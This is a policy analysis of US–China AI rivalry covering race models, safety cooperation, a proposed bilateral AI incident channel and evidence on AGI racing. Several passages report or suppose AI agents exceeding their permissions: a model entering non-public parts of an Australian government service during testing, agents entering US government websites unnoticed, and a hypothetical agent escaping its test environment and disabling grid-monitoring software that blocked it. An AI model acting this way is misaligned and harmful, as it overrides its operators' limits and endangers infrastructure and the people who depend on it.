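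When nearly level states know each other's capabilities, some luck in the outcome makes cutting corners much less rewarding, and both quickly become more careful. But a weak state that doesn't know its rival's capability assumes it is probably behind, so it keeps taking risks even when luck plays a larger part.

Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate the model with Cold War cases. In 1957 Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that his factories were "turning out missiles like sausages". The US Air Force believed the Soviet Union was far ahead, and the United States built missiles quickly. By 1961, when the Americans discovered their mistake, they had 40 intercontinental missiles and the Soviet Union had four. An honest and credible Soviet disclosure might have prevented the buildup. In the space race, by contrast, the Americans learned from the public success of Sputnik that they were narrowly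 behind, so they hurried their own program and launched a satellite four months later.

South Africa built nuclear weapons in secret without setting off a race. Most countries without nuclear weapons know how far behind they are and have not tried to catch up. The four cases fit the model but don't test it, because the researchers chose one to illustrate each combination of a large or small gap and public or private information. The missile case involved mass production as well as invention. Its clearest lesson may be that false information can be worse than none, and Khrushchev had a motive to exaggerate.

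### What the results depend on

The theoretical models treat a lead as a single number, but the size of the United States' lead over China depends on the measure. The best public Chinese models are only about three months behind, which suggests a race close enough that disclosure is dangerous. The American advantage in computing power is much larger. If that is the better measure of capability, disclosure might convince both sides that the leader can be careful without losing its lead. Each government can already test the other country's public models, so new disclosures would matter mostly for unreleased ones.

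Decisiveness can also change during a race. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of how much uranium-235 a bomb would need ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and scientists in rival countries were still publishing results on nuclear fission. By 1942 the American and British governments were much more confident that a bomb would work, and the race became faster and more secret. In 2023 Emery-Xu and colleagues described human-level AI as decades away and warned against acting on hype about rapid, certain progress. Their advice to disclose information in the early, uncertain stages of a technology is harder to apply to AI in 2026, when companies can predict much better what a larger training run will achieve.

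Both models also make assumptions that could exaggerate the danger of openness or hide some of its benefits:

- Safety always costs speed, at a fixed rate.
- The states act once and cannot make agreements.
- Any information they receive is true.
- A disaster harms every competitor equally. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) points out that Armstrong and colleagues imply this by giving every team a payoff of zero.

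The assumption about agreements may matter most, because two states that have agreed to hold back need to know something about each other's AI, or neither can respond if the other cheats. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) models a pact in which the laggard gives up one kind of technology and the leader shares other technical discoveries in return. Each side keeps to the pact because it is better off than it would be in a race. When technological leadership is very valuable, the pact can work only if the gap between the two sides is neither too small nor too large.

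Even the conclusion that a large lead makes a race safer depends on the model. Emery-Xu and colleagues describe an earlier model by Stafford and co-authors, in which competitors act over time and a larger gap raises the risk if enmity is high but lowers it if enmity is low. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) uses a related model and finds that a laggard that is only moderately hostile, or not very capable, does not use a risky technology unless it catches up. Whether American disclosure of a large lead would calm China therefore depends on how much Beijing fears an American victory, which none of these models measures.

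Evidence of danger may not be enough to restrain both governments, though some people hope it would be. In the model in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), competitors keep racing however large the shared catastrophe could be, because they stand to lose so much if they wait and come second. If the real race is like that, American test results showing that AI is more dangerous than Beijing thought would not be enough to slow China down. The same results could still help Chinese companies fix a particular fault.

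### What rivals could share in practice

Bucknall and colleagues asked whether technical cooperation in four areas would advance dangerous AI abilities in general, help a rival more than oneself, expose secrets, or give a partner the chance to do harm. They judged research on verification tools and on shared protocols less risky than shared infrastructure or joint evaluations.

A verification tool might, for example, confirm how much compute a company used in a training run. Two rivals are more likely to trust a tool that both helped to design. But work on the hardware could require sharing details of each country's chips, and a partner might hide a flaw in the tool that later allowed it to fake compliance. To make that harder, Bucknall and colleagues suggest developing the tools in the open and paying outsiders to find flaws. They also cite the Open Skies Treaty, under which countries flew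 over each other's territory with certified sensors of a fixed resolution, so they could agree in advance how much the observers would see.

Protocols are written procedures, such as the safety frameworks in which companies describe how they will identify and handle dangerous abilities. Companies in both countries have signed voluntary safety commitments. The two governments could compare these commitments, or agree on what counts as an AI incident, without giving each other access to any model. They could also write common standards for protecting model weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI system, while keeping their own security measures secret. The main danger is political, because countries and companies often try to write standards that favor themselves.

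Infrastructure includes computers and software for safety research. A shared computing cluster could run large safety experiments, but a partner could misuse or tamper with it. Simple testing software is less risky, and Britain and Singapore have each released such tools. Joint evaluations can require access to the models, and tests for cyberattack skills may involve military secrets. Research on whether tests are reliable, for example on whether the questions were in a model's training data, would reveal much less.

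These judgments concern only the risks of cooperation. Bucknall and colleagues did not compare the benefits of the four areas, so a topic could be easy to share because it matters little. *Promising Topics for US–China Dialogues on AI Safety and Governance*, a version of Siddiqui's comparison of American and Chinese documents published in January 2025, has a similar limitation. It looks for common ground and sets aside topics that would be too sensitive. It can help identify where talks would be easiest, but the topics it leaves out may include some of the most serious dangers.

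Siddiqui and colleagues found broad agreement on risks but rated the overlap on information disclosure as weak. The documents they reviewed mostly cover domestic policy, so they are not direct evidence of what either government would tell the other. Still, two governments with different ideas about what companies should disclose would have to agree on what to collect before exchanging it.

Researchers already share a good deal without waiting for their governments. American and Chinese researchers collaborate more than those of any other two countries, according to Bucknall and colleagues. On AI safety, China has been the Americans' largest foreign partner since 2017, although most American papers on the subject have no foreign co-author. Company staff also take part in some international work. For example, the Singapore AI Safety Institute's *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026) lists people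 from Alibaba, the Shanghai AI Laboratory, Anthropic and OpenAI. A government exchange would therefore add most by sharing useful information that is unpublished, but leaks of that information would also do the most damage.

### Locks on nuclear weapons

The United States has shared safety technology with a rival before. In the early 1960s, it gave the Soviet Union basic designs for permissive action links, locks that prevent anyone from detonating a nuclear weapon without authorization. An unauthorized Soviet launch could have killed millions of Americans, so the United States benefited from better Soviet locks even if it received nothing in return.

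Bucknall and colleagues explain that the early locks were simple enough for the Americans to describe without sharing sensitive information about the weapons themselves. Soviet engineers could take the basic idea and design locks for their own warheads. The exchange was worthwhile for the United States even without inspecting those warheads, because the designs had cost it little and any lock the Soviet Union installed made both countries safer.

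An American company could similarly describe a general method for monitoring AI agents without handing over its own monitoring software, which might reveal how the company's models work or how to evade the monitor. The precedent would not cover a safety method that could not be explained without also explaining the model it was built for. It is also a weak guide to sharing information about capabilities or plans, since the locks did not reveal how many weapons the United States had or how it meant to use them. The comparison is further limited because some safety methods make AI more useful, while a lock does not make a bomb more powerful.

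### Does safety research also make AI more capable?

Critics of cooperation can reasonably fear that a Chinese company would use a shared safety method, such as training a model on people's ratings of its answers, mainly to build a better product. Research ties have helped Chinese technology before. Microsoft set up a research center in China in 1998, and in 2015 a team there introduced a neural network design that greatly advanced AI worldwide. The center's first head, Kai-Fu Lee, later founded a leading Chinese AI company. This was ordinary AI research, not safety work, but it shows that cooperation can spread skills as well as results.

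Bucknall and colleagues reply that the problem varies from one area to another:

- Verification: A tool that confirms how much compute a company used does nothing to improve the company's model. Mathematical proofs about a model's behavior are a possible exception, because they could uncover properties its developers did not know about.
- Protocols: These mostly write down what both sides already know.
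- Infrastructure: General research software can speed up the development of stronger AI, though the added effect may be small because so much software already exists.
- Evaluations: Testing a model does not improve it directly, but testers look for ways to bring out its best performance. They found, for example, that models did much better on many tasks when told to "think step by step", and developers later built that instruction into some products.

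The objection is therefore strongest for evaluations. A precise test for a dangerous ability could also help someone trying to build that ability measure their progress. Rivals could avoid much of this risk by not sharing such tests or their best methods for drawing out a model's abilities.

In the race models' two-team example, a shared method that made both sides faster by the same amount would change neither the leader's lead nor the risk of disaster. If the method helped only the laggard and cut the lead from 0.2 to 0.1, the chance of disaster would rise from 0.8 to 0.9. The leader would get nothing in return, because the laggard never wins in this example and its precautions therefore don't matter.

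In that example, though, only the winner's AI can cause a disaster. When Emery-Xu and colleagues dropped this assumption, the loser's precautions also affected everyone's safety. Suppose the two sides count equally and have safety levels of 0.6 and 0.2, for an overall level of 0.4. A method that raised the less safe side's level to 0.4 would raise the overall level to 0.5, if nothing else changed. AI resembles this case more closely, since companies in both countries already run powerful systems and either country's systems could do damage abroad. The United States could therefore gain from safer Chinese AI even if the same method made that AI a little more capable.

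This argument would not persuade a government that cares mainly about being first. *Against racing to AGI* (2025), which criticizes that goal, describes two priorities that come with it, avoiding anything that slows one's own AI and trying to slow the competitor's. An official with these priorities would object to almost any method that helped a Chinese company, even if it made the company's models much safer. But Bucknall and colleagues note that some research could advance dangerous abilities so much that a country might decide not to do it even alone. Keeping Chinese researchers out of such a project would not remove the danger, and if an American laboratory published the results, China would have them anyway.

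## How would a channel for warning each other of AI incidents work?

In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for warning each other of AI incidents. They have not published any rules for it, and by early December there was no public sign that it was running. If it opens, a warning could help a country under attack defend itself even if it distrusted the sender. It would be harder to persuade that country that the attack was an accident, because a government behind a deliberate attack could send the same message.

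### From Beijing to Washington

AI was a small part of the Beijing summit in May. The two governments announced they would hold talks on it, but neither explicitly mentioned competition over technology in its readout, according to CSIS's *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed, and Left Unsaid, About U.S.-China Tech Competition*. Fudan University (2026), however, credited the meeting with bringing AI into "a more pragmatic framework" for dialogue. Four months later, Kimmel still found the details of the planned talks "scant".

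The incident channel came out of trade negotiations. On the weekend before Xi's September visit to Washington, Bessent met a Chinese team led by Vice Premier He Lifeng, who handles trade with the United States. According to Berkowitz, Bessent focused on creating the channel. *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) reports that the American side proposed alerts for AI incidents that threaten national security. China's commerce ministry described the AI part of the meeting as the two countries' first dialogue on AI, held within the eighth round of their economic and trade consultations. In Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026), the ministry's spokesperson lists tariff cuts and new trade bodies in some detail but does not mention alerts.

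Both governments published the results after the summit. The American text is the White House fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026). The news report *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the relevant passages from both sides.

| | White House | Chinese government |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
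| Purpose | Exchange views on risks and benefits | Exchange views on risks and benefits |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Incidents | A bilateral communication channel for "SI incidents" | A bilateral communication channel for "AI incidents" |

The two texts are almost identical except for the name they use for AI. The channel therefore has a firmer basis than the Shenzhen understanding on military AI, which only American officials have described. But each government wrote only one sentence about the channel.

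The two governments still disagreed about global rules for AI after the agreement. Kratsios, the White House science adviser, wrote that the dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", according to Stan. China's Foreign Ministry still wanted the United Nations to lead but was willing to keep talking to the United States through the new dialogue, Xinhua reported. A warning line between Washington and Beijing suits both positions because it makes no rules for other countries, though it would also leave those countries without a warning.

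### Did the November round take place?

Neither government appears to have announced a separate meeting of the AI dialogue in November. On 8 October a Bloomberg reporter asked the Chinese Foreign Ministry when the dialogue would first meet and whether senior officials would attend. The spokesperson told them to ask the "competent department", without naming it, according to the financial news site Wallstreetcn.

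In a speech on 10 November, Bessent said the Shenzhen summit would advance the dialogue. He expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping people in command of them, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). A week later, the governments had still not announced a date for a separate exchange, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

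The presidents met two days after that. In the Chinese readout, Xi says communication between the two countries' teams must keep up with communication between their leaders. Trump, according to the same readout, proposed more cooperation on "super intelligence", farm products and energy. The readout does not mention a round of the dialogue or the incident channel. Trump told NBC that he and Xi thought it good to have "at least minimum guardrails" but had not defined them, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). Euronews' *US President Trump rejects global AI regulation* (2026) reported that he also warned in Shenzhen that regulation could hamper innovation.

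Officials may have met without publicity, or the governments may count the AI discussion in Shenzhen as the promised exchange, since the September round was also part of a larger meeting. But news outlets reported the first meeting of the countries' new trade board, on 13 November, and the lack of any similar report about AI makes a separate round unlikely.

The channel is probably not running either. On 10 November Bessent still described it as something the two sides had agreed to establish. Ten days later he listed the results of Shenzhen in an interview, and the Reuters report of it, carried by AsiaOne, did not mention the channel. The two governments could have opened it quietly, but they would have little reason to, since both publicized the agreement.

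### Six choices the governments have to make

The public statements settle very little about how the channel would work.

| Choice | What officials have said | Settled? |
|---|---|---|
| What counts as an incident | "AI incidents" in the joint results; Bessent adds that they must be serious | No |
| Who may send a warning | Either government | Partly: no office named |
| Who receives it | The other government | Partly: no office named |
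| How the receiver authenticates it | Nothing | No |
| How much the sender must disclose | Nothing | No |
| What the receiver does next | Nothing | No |

How often the two countries would use the channel depends on how they define an incident. In June 2026, during an internal training and evaluation exercise, an OpenAI model entered parts of an Australian government statistics service that were not open to the public. OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the model reached records of individual patients, according to EconoTimes. If the service had been Chinese, the United States would have had to warn China under a rule based on unauthorized access, but probably not under a rule based on harm. Requiring warnings of "serious" incidents would not settle which test applies. A list of observable events would be easier to apply, because officials could check it without first agreeing on how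 bad the damage was. One such event would be an AI system entering, without authorization, a network that runs power, water or hospitals in the other country.

Open-weight models complicate the definition further. Bessent spoke of each country giving notice of incidents involving its own models. But a criminal in a third country could download a Chinese model and use it against an American hospital without the developer or Beijing knowing. An American company that runs a closed model on its own servers can find misuse in its records. Under the same rule, Washington would therefore have more incidents to report than Beijing, and China could seem to be hiding some.

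Only governments would send warnings under the agreement, but companies will usually learn of an accident first. An engineer would have to convince managers, who might consult lawyers before calling an official, and the official might then need a minister's approval. An agent that copies itself could spread widely in that time. The governments could reduce the delay by requiring companies to report within a few hours and by letting a technical office send a first notice without a minister's approval. Leaders may resist this because the notice could embarrass them before they knew what had happened, but political approval would probably take longest for the most embarrassing incidents.

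Which office receives a warning matters just as much, because the warning has to reach both the people who can block an intrusion and those who might order retaliation. Bessent and He have led the talks, but neither the US Treasury nor a trade negotiating team defends electricity networks. In 2013 the United States and Russia divided this work for cyberattacks. Their computer emergency teams were to exchange technical data, their round-the-clock Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers were to pass formal notices, and a phone line linked senior officials in the White House and the Kremlin. The United States and China may also end up with more than one line. In September they agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communication between their armed forces, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). They would then have to decide which line to use if an AI agent entered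 a military network.

Engineers know how to verify that a message came from the other government, using a dedicated encrypted line, keys that officials exchange in person, and regular test messages. Text is safer than an ordinary phone call, since AI can now imitate a minister's voice. But an authenticated warning can still be false, because the sender may be lying or mistaken.

The Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident is a useful model for disclosure. Governments adopted it in 1986 after the Soviet Union was slow to report the Chernobyl disaster, and the United States and China both belong to it. It lists what a country must report, including the time and place of the accident, its likely cause, and the general character of the radioactive release. An AI version could require the sender to report when the agent escaped, which networks it has reached, which internet addresses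 it is using, and what the sender has done to stop it. This would fit Chan's advice, reported by EconoTimes, that cooperation could start with technical information that reveals nothing sensitive.

The hardest item to disclose would be a software flaw that the agent was exploiting and that was not publicly known. The receiver would need to know about the flaw to fix it, but could also use it against others. The sender's own intelligence service might also have been relying on it.

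The receiver also needs to know what to do with a warning. According to EconoTimes, Christopher LaRoche wrote in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that the two countries lack shared criteria for giving notice and a common understanding of how to respond. A promise not to retaliate would be unwise, because an attacker could then send a false warning to buy time. The receiver could instead agree to acknowledge the message within an hour, name a technical contact, and ask questions before striking back at computers in the sender's country. The two sides would also have to decide whether the sender may help stop the agent. A company might know a command that shuts the agent down, but sending it could mean entering the victim's network a second time.

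### A runaway agent in the American power grid

Suppose a company in Hangzhou is testing an AI agent, and the agent escapes its test environment. It looks for more computing power, breaks into an American electricity company, and disables the software that operators use to monitor the grid, because that software keeps shutting it out. Nobody in the Chinese government ordered this or knows about it.

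American investigators would see an intrusion from Chinese internet addresses. The US government has accused Chinese state hackers of hiding in American infrastructure to disrupt it in a war. Beijing denies this. The investigators would probably conclude that the attack was deliberate. If it happened during a crisis over Taiwan, the president's advisers might recommend a cyberattack on China's grid, or interpret the blackout as the start of a larger operation.

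Now suppose the company tells Beijing within two hours, and Beijing uses the channel to send the time of the escape, a list of addresses, and the passwords the agent has stolen. The electricity company could block the addresses, change the passwords, and look for copies of the agent where the list suggests they are. These steps would help even if American officials thought the rest of the message was false. They could also compare the list with their own records, and a match would show that at least part of the warning was accurate.

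The effect on American officials' view of China's intentions is harder to predict. It depends on how likely Beijing would be to send the same message after a deliberate attack. In the following illustration, with invented numbers, the officials initially see a 20% chance that the intrusion is an accident.

| What Beijing does | How likely after an accident | How likely after a deliberate attack | American estimate that it was an accident |
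|---|---|---|---|
| Stays silent | 40% | 70% | 13% |
| Sends a bare assurance | 30% | 25% | 23% |
| Sends details that stop the agent | 30% | 5% | 60% |

The last column follows from Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief on new evidence. For the bare assurance, the chance of an accident followed by such a message is 0.2 × 0.30 = 0.06, and the chance of an attack followed by one is 0.8 × 0.25 = 0.20. The probability of an accident given the assurance is therefore 0.06 / (0.06 + 0.20), or about 23%, barely more than the 20% before the message. Details that let the other side stop the agent are much more persuasive because an attacker would rarely share them.

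Once a channel exists, the Americans can also learn from China's silence. In the illustration, silence lowers their estimate of the chance of an accident from 20% to 13%, since a government with an innocent explanation had an easy way to give it. If the Hangzhou company hid the accident from Beijing, Beijing couldn't report it, and China would look guilty. A channel therefore gives each government a new reason to make its companies report quickly.

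American officials might reject even a detailed warning. Any state hacker could use "our AI did it" as an excuse, and each use would make it less believable. Beijing would also be relying on the company's account, which could be wrong. An attacker willing to sacrifice one operation could reveal its details to protect another. Beijing could answer some of these doubts by letting American investigators question the company's engineers and read its records. If an American AI agent got into China's grid, Chinese officials would likewise suspect the NSA.

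A country's safety record before the accident would matter too, as it did in the Thailand dialogue's exercise about a faulty weapon. The exchange of testing methods that Bessent expected could help build such a record, though it would not be part of the channel.

### The Moscow-Washington hotline and the 1971 agreement

Berkowitz notes that some people have likened the new channel to a Cold War "red telephone". The 1963 line between Moscow and Washington was a pair of teleprinters, machines that send and print text. Each leader wrote in his own language. Text gave the other side time to translate and think, and it left an exact record. Operators sent test messages every hour, so each side knew the line worked and somebody was at the other end.

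In June 1967, the United States used its hotline to Moscow to send something like an incident warning. During the war between Israel and its Arab neighbors, Israeli forces attacked an American intelligence ship, the USS Liberty, in the Mediterranean. American carrier aircraft took off toward the ship, and the Soviet Union could have mistaken them for the start of an American intervention. President Lyndon Johnson wrote to Soviet premier Alexei Kosygin that the aircraft were going only to investigate. Kosygin replied that he had passed the message on to Egypt. Soviet forces could easily check Johnson's claim by watching where the aircraft went.

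The hotline had no rules about when to use it until September 1971, when the United States and the Soviet Union added some in an agreement on reducing the risk of nuclear war. Each promised to notify the other immediately of an "accidental, unauthorized or any other unexplained incident" that might involve a nuclear detonation and could create a risk of war. The country that owned the weapon also had to make every effort to render it harmless or destroy it. The two governments would use the hotline for urgent messages. The agreement therefore settled much of what the public texts on the AI channel leave open, including which incidents require a warning, how soon to send it, which line to use, and what the sender must do first.

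It also required warnings from the side that noticed a possible threat: each country had to notify the other if its missile warning systems detected unidentified objects or signs of interference that could create a risk of war. Bessent has described alerts from the country whose model is involved. But in the Hangzhou example, the American electricity company might notice the agent before the developer did. A rule that let Washington ask whether the agent came from China, and required Beijing to investigate and answer, could save hours. It would also help with open-weight models, whose developers cannot see what other people do with them.

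The nuclear rules were easier to write because both governments owned every weapon they had to report on, and a nuclear detonation is unmistakable. An AI incident may begin inside a private company, look like ordinary hacking for days, and continue after the company has shut down its own copy of the AI. Neither government could be sure of meeting a duty to "render harmless" an agent that is already running on computers in several countries.

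### The Defense Telephone Link

The United States and China already have a crisis line between their defense ministries, the Defense Telephone Link, which they agreed to set up in 2008. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon that had crossed the United States, Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin tried to use the link to reach his Chinese counterpart. Kimmel recounts that China's armed forces did not connect the call. China's defense ministry later said the American action had not created the right atmosphere for a conversation. Beijing refused the call to show its anger, not because of a technical fault, and Kimmel warns that a hotline could go unused in the same way after a politically sensitive AI incident.

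A written message would avoid part of the problem, because it arrives whether or not anyone agrees to talk. An engineer in the receiving country could act on a list of addresses while the two governments were still refusing to speak. The receiving country would also have more reason to listen. In 2023 the United States wanted to discuss something it had already done, and China had little to gain by listening, but a country whose power grid was failing would want the information. For AI, the greater danger may be that the country responsible sends nothing, because its leaders don't want to admit the accident or haven't heard about it.

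The balloon also shows how a claim of accident can fail to persuade. China said it was a civilian weather airship that winds had blown off course. The United States called it a surveillance balloon and rejected the explanation, though American officials later said winds probably had pushed it off its intended route. China may have been telling the truth about the route, but few Americans believed it because they did not accept its account of the balloon's purpose. A warning about a runaway agent could also be disbelieved if the sender described a hacking tool as an ordinary product.

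Routine use would make the AI channel harder to abandon. Hourly or daily tests would quickly show if one side had stopped staffing it, and small notices would give staff on both sides practice working together before a crisis. The governments could also promise to keep the line open when they suspend other talks. According to China's commerce ministry, the AI dialogue is currently part of the trade consultations. The two countries' trade truce expires in January 2027 unless they carry out their agreement to maintain it. If the incident channel stays within the trade consultations, a dispute over tariffs could close it.

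## Is either country racing to build AGI, and could it prove that it is not?

Several American companies appear to be racing to build AGI, while the Chinese government so far appears to want something else. The US government is harder to judge because it wants to win at AI but rarely says what winning means. Some Chinese companies are also harder to judge because they want AGI but have far less computing power than their American rivals. Neither government could prove today that it was holding back.

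### What counts as racing

*Against racing to AGI* defines a country as racing if its actions in frontier AI are mainly meant to speed up its own development so that it reaches AGI before others. Heavy spending alone does not meet this definition, since a government could spend the money on hospital software or factory robots. Outsiders cannot observe a country's motive, so they have to infer it from what its government says and funds and what its companies are trying to build.

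According to the paper, the case for racing usually rests on four beliefs: AGI is possible soon, it would let its owner dominate everyone else, national security depends on who gets it, and a rival is racing too. Proof of restraint could change only the last belief, and some advocates would still favor racing. In the paper's illustration of their view, each country scores 3 if both hold back, but a country that races alone scores 4, so it gains by racing even when it is sure the other has stopped. The paper rejects this view because racing raises the risk of catastrophe for the winner as well. It accepts that racing may be warranted against a rival that is certain to race, so evidence about the rival's plans matters a great deal to anyone who agrees.

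### China's aims

In April 2026 Chan told Congress that Chinese policymakers are not aiming for AGI and instead want to use AI to improve many parts of the economy. As evidence, Chan cited the 2017 AI development plan and the newer "AI Plus" initiative, two national programs meant to bring AI into manufacturing, healthcare, education, research and government services. Chen Zhimin's People's Daily essay *中国引领人工智能全球治理的三重路径* (2026) describes similar priorities, including cheaper access to AI for small companies. But Chen also writes that China will speed up breakthroughs in AI's basic theory and core technology under its current five-year plan, and a country seeking AGI would need those too.

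China's spending can also be interpreted in more than one way. Robots and other physical uses of AI are a main target of a new $138 billion state venture fund, which supports Chan's account. But the state is also backing what Chan calls a "Manhattan Project-like program" to make advanced chips without foreign help. Factories and hospitals could use those chips, but so could a company training an AGI. Chan attributes China's focus on applications partly to Beijing's priorities and partly to shortages of chips and capital. To the extent that the focus is due to shortages, it could change once China has more of both.

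Some Chinese companies are more ambitious than their government. Chan acknowledges that DeepSeek and Alibaba talk about achieving AGI. Others speak openly about recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI with less and less human help. According to jacquesthibs (2026), in *Trump on superintelligence*, Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training", and Tencent's chief AI scientist calls self-improvement "a very plain idea". To the blogger, Chinese companies seem to have come to believe in AGI but not in superintelligence. If so, they may want AGI as a very good product and not expect it to decide which country dominates the world.

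An essay in *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, is some evidence that Beijing is thinking about such systems. *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战* (2026), published on 16 November under the pen name Qing Yuan, warned that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints. It added that during an "intelligence explosion" AI might develop unintended goals and even threaten human survival. A second *Qiushi* article, *人工智能全球治理面临哪些现实挑战* (2026), repeated the passage 11 days later. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment called it the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative outlet, though jacquesthibs notes that some readers take it as the journal's own view and not as a change of policy.

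The essay recommends that countries begin with less sensitive subjects, such as climate warnings, public health and disaster relief, and that governments leave companies room to experiment while drawing red lines. It blames "certain countries" and their export controls for the lack of trust that blocks joint risk assessment. It does not ask anyone to slow down. Someone who believes an intelligence explosion is possible might try to prevent it, or might decide to reach it first, as some Americans have. The essay therefore shows that influential people in Beijing take the danger seriously, but it is weak evidence of what they would do.

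Chinese officials have other reasons for caution. The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) reported in September that policymakers had been preparing for some of the risks that Anthropic's researchers describe. *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026), from the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank in Washington, argues that an AI causing chaos across China would threaten the Communist Party's hold on power. It adds that Beijing probably fears a hastily released American model more than a Chinese one.

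### American aims

American officials talk about racing much more openly. The administration's AI Action Plan has "Winning the Race" in its title. In September 2026 Trump said he wanted to stay ahead of China "because whoever wins AI wins" (ChinaTechNews, *Trump downplays AI curbs as US races China for tech lead*, 2026). Later that month he told the UN General Assembly that the United States would reject any global mechanism to control the technology (Stan, *'Always under human control'*, 2026). He has also called fears about AI a "hoax". Bessent said the United States can't pause "because the Chinese won't pause."

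Very little of this mentions AGI. To Trump, winning might mean selling the most chips and software, having the strongest military AI, or staying ahead. The clearest official call for an AGI race came in 2024, when a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a government program, modeled on the Manhattan Project, to acquire AGI. The commission cannot start such a program itself.

The administration has also slowed American companies in ways that a government racing to build AGI might avoid. It used export controls to take Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models off the market for weeks and had OpenAI limit the release of GPT-5.6, according to the Center for American Progress. It exempted Chinese open-weight models from its testing framework, so American models faced more restrictions at home than Chinese ones did. But these restrictions limited who could use the models and did not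 stop the companies from building new ones. CFR's *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* reports that in June the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from its two newest models. A government might give that order either to protect its lead or because it was worried about safety.

The case that Americans are racing to build AGI is strongest for the companies. In April, Chan put the 2026 spending plans of Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft at $650 billion, compared with Alibaba's plan to spend $53 billion over three years. By October the four American plans totaled as much as $740 billion, according to figures in Fortune's *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree*. Much of that money pays for running existing products, so the companies' stated goals are better evidence. OpenAI aims to build a "truly automated AI researcher"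 in less than two years, according to Yang Chen's Chinese news report *AI面临失控？* (2026). OpenAI also says its AI agents already do three days of work for every one that its human researchers do, according to Kahn's *OpenAI lays out its progress towards 'recursive self-improvement'* (2026).

American AI companies compete with one another at least as much as with China. OpenAI would still want to beat Anthropic even if Beijing proved that it had given up on AGI.

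From China, though, American companies and their government can look as if they are working together. Zhou Li (2026) writes in *从技术变革到全球治理* that the United States treats AI as a tool of national security. Zhou presents Stargate, a $500 billion data center project led by private companies, as a government attempt to secure the country's advantage. An American who reads about China's chip program could make the same kind of inference about Beijing.

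### Evidence that would change the picture

How China uses additional chips would be the most informative evidence. If Beijing steered most of them to one or two laboratories for training, Chan's account would look wrong. If they went mainly to cloud services, factories and hospitals, his account would look much stronger, because a chip shortage could no longer explain that choice. An official plan that gave AGI a budget and a deadline would also be strong evidence that China is racing to build it.

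A Chinese decision to stop publishing model weights would be harder to interpret. A country hoping to dominate others through AI would have reason to keep its best models secret. But some experts took Xi's July speech on "secure and controllable" AI as a hint that Beijing might restrict open-weight models for safety reasons.

A federal AGI program, or a law limiting how fast companies could develop AI, would settle much of the dispute over whether the United States is racing. Bessent said that America can't pause because China won't, so if China showed credible restraint, he would have to change his position or find another reason. The Center for American Progress hopes that Chinese restraint would change the American position but admits that it might not.

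### Why peaceful statements persuade few people

Both presidents have offered reassurance. According to the Chinese readout, Xi told Trump in September that the two countries should draw on each other's strengths and "not guard against each other". Trump wrote the same day that he wanted to leave AI as it was and that this was "China's position also". Such statements are easy to make, and a government secretly racing to build AGI would have good reason to make them too.

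A government could also truthfully say in September that it has no AGI program, then start one in January after a breakthrough or an election.

Governments may also not know what their companies are doing. In September OpenAI confirmed that its AI agents had got into websites of the Commerce Department and the Securities and Exchange Commission in the middle of the year. The company had not noticed at the time, according to *The AI “owners” are in and out of control* (Görgen, 2026). If OpenAI did not know what its agents were doing, American officials could hardly have vouched for them to China. Beijing has more power over its companies, but a Chinese company could still hide a training run from officials.

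### Grading costly signals

An action counts as a costly signal of restraint only if a racing country would be unlikely to take it. Publishing safety research, for example, may take a lot of work, but a racing country could do it without losing much time. An action is also more convincing if the other country can see it and the country that took it cannot quickly undo it.

The grades below are rough judgments of how far each step would show that a country is not racing to AGI. A step with a low grade may still make AI safer.

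| Step | Can a rival see it? | Would it hurt a racing country? | Easy to reverse? | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Publishing spending | Yes, for companies that report it | No | Yes | Weak |
| Letting outsiders test models before release | Only through the testers | Somewhat, through delays and leaks | Yes, unless a law requires it | Moderate, if the rival trusts the testers |
| Delaying a release | Yes | Little, if the company uses the model itself | Yes | Weak |
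| Delaying training | Hardly | Yes | Yes, but the lost time is gone | Strong if a rival can check it, otherwise weak |
| Removing dangerous material from training | Partly, if the weights are public | Little | Not in published copies, but the next model can differ | Weak |

Published spending is evidence of a country's capacity, but not of its intentions. Companies like to announce large investments because these impress customers and shareholders. A low figure would reassure a rival only if the rival believed that the figure was complete and that the company could have spent more.

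Outside testing reveals more. In September 2026 Anthropic committed to giving independent evaluators continuing access similar to what its employees have. The evaluators are meant to examine both the finished models and how the company trains them, and to report incidents. They could notice if the company broke a promise to slow down. But METR, the evaluator Anthropic names as an example, is American, and Chinese officials might not believe its reports. No law requires Anthropic to provide this access, so the company could also withdraw it.

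Delaying a model's release costs a company sales, but it can be a misleading sign of restraint. The company may still be using the model to write code and run experiments, so that its research continues at full speed. A rival might even find the delay alarming, because it cannot test the company's best model.

Delaying training affects a race more directly. According to *Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'* (Parekh 2026), Anthropic has postponed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks. That is nearly half of China's recent 93-day lag in public models, so a company intent on keeping its lead would be reluctant to wait that long. But Anthropic may lose less than six weeks overall, because its staff can use the time to improve the software and data for the next run. Chinese officials also have little evidence besides Anthropic's word that the delay is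 real.
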